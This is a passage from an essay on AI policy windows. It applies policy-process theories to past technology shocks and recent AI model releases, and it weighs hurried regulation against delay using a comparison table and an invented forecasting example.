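Proposals also need policy entrepreneurs to promote them. Kingdon thought these people could work almost anywhere, including elected office, interest groups and research organisations. He compared them to business entrepreneurs, who invest in the hope of a future return (i2Insights, *A primer on policy entrepreneurs*, 2017). That hope gives them a reason to keep promoting a proposal after journalists lose interest.

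*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, adds that policy entrepreneurs need relationships with officials before a crisis, because otherwise nobody will hear their proposals in time. The post also notes that there is little research on what AI advocates should say when a crisis comes.

Outside groups can't pass a law. Herweg and colleagues therefore distinguish the policy entrepreneur, who develops and promotes a proposal, from the "political entrepreneur", an elected leader willing to assemble a majority for it. In California, Scott Wiener was both. His success with SB 53, after the veto of SB 1047, is the best evidence that persistent supporters matter. The best counterexample is President Clinton's ban on federal funding for human cloning. He issued it ten days after the news about Dolly, too soon for a new campaign to have made much difference.

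### Why policy stays the same and then changes quickly

Kingdon's framework focuses more on how a window opens than on why nothing happens for long periods beforehand. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed this with punctuated equilibrium theory, in which long periods of stability alternate with short bursts of major change.

*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011) explains that senior officials can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most of them to small groups of specialists, agencies and interest groups. Each group shares a way of understanding its issue, called a "policy image". Members often describe the issue as technical or largely solved, which discourages outsiders. If they keep outsiders out, they have a "policy monopoly", and policy changes only slightly from year to year.

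Outsiders who dislike the arrangement can try another venue, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. Scholars call this "venue shopping". People in the new venue may see the issue differently, and their involvement attracts more attention and more participants. As the old image loses support, change can suddenly speed up.

Private companies held something like a policy monopoly on AI safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane acknowledged in September 2026 that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks. Mythos disrupted this arrangement by making a model's abilities a matter of bank security and national defence, which brought in the Treasury and the National Security Agency.

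The theory also helps explain why preparation matters. A release can change an issue's image in a day, but it can't create a sympathetic committee or a legislator who understands the subject. Advocates develop these during quiet years, partly by trying another venue when one fails. While Congress was gridlocked between 2019 and 2022, American states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026). Lehane now hopes states will agree on similar rules that Congress can later adopt, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

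Baumgartner and Jones caution against equating a burst of change with a single event, because an event can start a long process. A release might therefore contribute to a law that passes only after several later events.

Speed matters because attention may move on while a slow institution is still holding hearings. Clinton's funding ban also shows what a president can do with existing authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force gave leading AI developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, while Congress was still discussing drafts. The strongest counterexample is the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed eleven months after Sputnik.

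### Time and competing frames

The calendar affects a legislature more than a president. The strongest evidence that timing matters is the bipartisan Senate talks that stalled in September 2026 as the midterms approached. The education act is a counterexample here too, because Congress finished it about two months before the 1958 midterms. But its supporters had been working on it since the previous autumn, so an approaching election may do less damage to a nearly finished bill.

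Unlike a capability release, an election has a date known well in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity* advises people to have proposals ready before a new president's first 100 days. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* recommends preparing for the period right after the 2026 midterms and passing something before the next primaries.

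Conditions in early 2027 look better than they did in September. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the party's growing interest in AI's dangers. If a release came that spring, Congress would have new leaders, several bills already drafted and more than a year before the next general election. President Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

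Even with enough time, officials may not draw the lesson an advocate wants. Herweg and colleagues stress that policymakers often face ambiguity, where the same event can be interpreted in several ways and more information does not settle the matter. The frame they adopt affects which venue seems responsible and which proposals seem relevant. If a release looks like evidence that a rival is catching up, proposals for more research money and faster construction seem relevant, while a proposal for safety tests looks like a handicap.

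The response to DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of how framing AI as a race with China crowds out oversight of American developers. The Fable 5 order is the best counterexample, because it led an American company to take two models offline even though the administration that issued it was determined to stay ahead of China.

### The cases compared

The table shows how well the main cases meet the conditions. "Trusted source" includes officials seeing the ability themselves, and "No stronger frame" means that talk of a race or national competitiveness did not displace the case for caution.

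| Case | Specific harm | Trusted source | Ready proposal | Quick venue | Organised group | Enough time | No stronger frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, education act | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Law promoting science education |
| Dolly, funding ban | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Binding limit on federal money |
| Bird flu in ferrets | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Oversight of funded research |
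| AlphaGo, China's plan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Promotion, uncertain influence |
| GPT-3, US Congress | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Little visible effect |
| ChatGPT, British summit | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Non-binding declaration, new institute |
| ChatGPT, EU rules | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding rules |
| DeepSeek-R1, US | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Promotion, limits on DeepSeek |
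| Mythos Preview, June 2 order | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Voluntary testing |
| Fable 5, export controls | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Binding for 18 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, US Congress | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No law by early December 2026 |

These ratings are judgements made with the outcomes already known, which makes it easy to find the conditions in cases where something happened. Several could reasonably be different, especially the ratings for specific harm, since nearly any technology can harm particular people.

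The table suggests that venue and time should be considered together, because officials need enough time for the procedure they have to use. Congress was slow both after Sputnik and in September 2026, but it had most of a year after Sputnik and only a few weeks in 2026.

A release needs much less to attract attention than to produce a policy decision. ChatGPT became famous without a specific harm, a proposal or a campaign, mainly because anybody could try it. For a release to reach the agenda, some official must also believe that there is a problem to solve. A specific harm and a trusted source make that more likely, but the harm can be very general, as the British summit shows.

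Herweg and colleagues describe a separate "decision window", which opens once an issue is on the agenda. The political entrepreneur then tries to build a majority through concessions and package deals. The Senate talks of 2026 failed at about this point. Senators accepted that there was a problem and had texts to negotiate over, but could not settle their differences.

A decision requires, almost by definition, an institution with authority, enough time to use it and something to adopt. Less obviously, these should exist before the release. Existing authority seems close to necessary for action within weeks, because every quick and binding measure in the table relied on it. A ready proposal seems nearly as important for a law, but not for a temporary order.

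The remaining conditions help but are not necessary. Governments have acted without a specific harm, without an organised group, and despite a race with a rival. An organised group may matter more for laws that restrict a popular technology, because someone has to outlast the opposition, but there are too few such laws to be sure.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose that in March 2027 a company shows that its new model can break into the control systems of small water plants. Federal security officials watch the demonstration, which takes place at a plant whose operator has agreed to the test, and nobody is harmed. The water utilities' trade association immediately asks for protection. An existing proposal would require developers to warn the utilities and give them time to make repairs before releasing such a model. A federal agency already has the authority to impose this rule and says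 it is willing to use it.

A forecaster might give the issue a 60% chance of reaching the federal agenda and, if it does, a 40% chance of leading to a binding federal rule within a year. The chance of both is 24%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the estimates change when a condition is missing.

| Version of the release | Chance of reaching the agenda | Chance of a binding rule if it does | Overall chance |
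|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| No ready proposal | 60% | 15% | 9% |
| No willing venue | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Neither | 60% | 3% | about 2% |

The water plants and the model are the same in every row, and newspapers might cover the demonstration just as heavily in each. But the chance of a rule falls by more than half without a proposal and by three quarters without a venue. Herweg and colleagues would expect the lack of a proposal to also make it harder for the issue to reach the agenda, in which case the 9% estimate is too high.

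The most likely outcome also changes. If no proposal is ready, officials may ask the company to delay its release, which requires little drafting. If the agency decides it lacks authority, the issue goes to Congress, where hearings and letters are more likely than a law in the first year. The utilities' association might then turn to state legislatures. If a Chinese company had shown the same ability a week earlier, the forecaster should lower the estimate again, though Congress might become more willing to pay for repairs.

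A forecaster could write down such estimates before many real releases and check them afterwards. If releases without a ready proposal led to binding rules as often as releases with one, the claim about proposals would be wrong.

### Are hurried rules worse than no rules?

People who prepare to exploit a policy window assume that quick action is desirable. Critics can reasonably object that alarmed officials write poor rules and that the largest companies are best placed to influence those rules. These companies already have lawyers, draft bills and access to officials when the window opens. They can also afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller competitor.

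The Senate talks of September 2026 illustrate the danger of legislating in a hurry. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Senators in a hurry might have accepted a lasting loss of state power in return for federal rules that proved weak. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

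OpenAI's record adds to the suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* argues that the company has proposed ideas it had helped defeat in California. Lehane answers that federal rules should apply only to a handful of rich laboratories and should not entrench incumbents. Exempting small developers addresses the cost of compliance, but it doesn't stop large developers from shaping their own rules.

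The main reply is that waiting is risky too, because policy windows close. Lehane called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and warned that the greater risk was waiting too long. He had an interest in the outcome, but independent researchers have made a similar argument. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that demands for more evidence helped the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that help governments identify and study AI's risks, and list 15 goals for such rules. This is a good answer to much of the objection, because an unnecessary reporting requirement wastes some money, while a mistaken licensing system could keep competitors out for years.

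Drafting bills in advance also helps, because a legislature can then quickly pass one that took a long time to write. This works only if groups other than AI companies can afford to write them.

Missing a window can lead to better proposals. By December 2026, Congress was discussing three detailed bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws. For people who want strong rules, these terms are better than September's, but none of the bills has passed.

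One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay would give officials time to write careful tests, but until those were ready, the government would again rely mainly on an emergency power, as it did with Fable 5.
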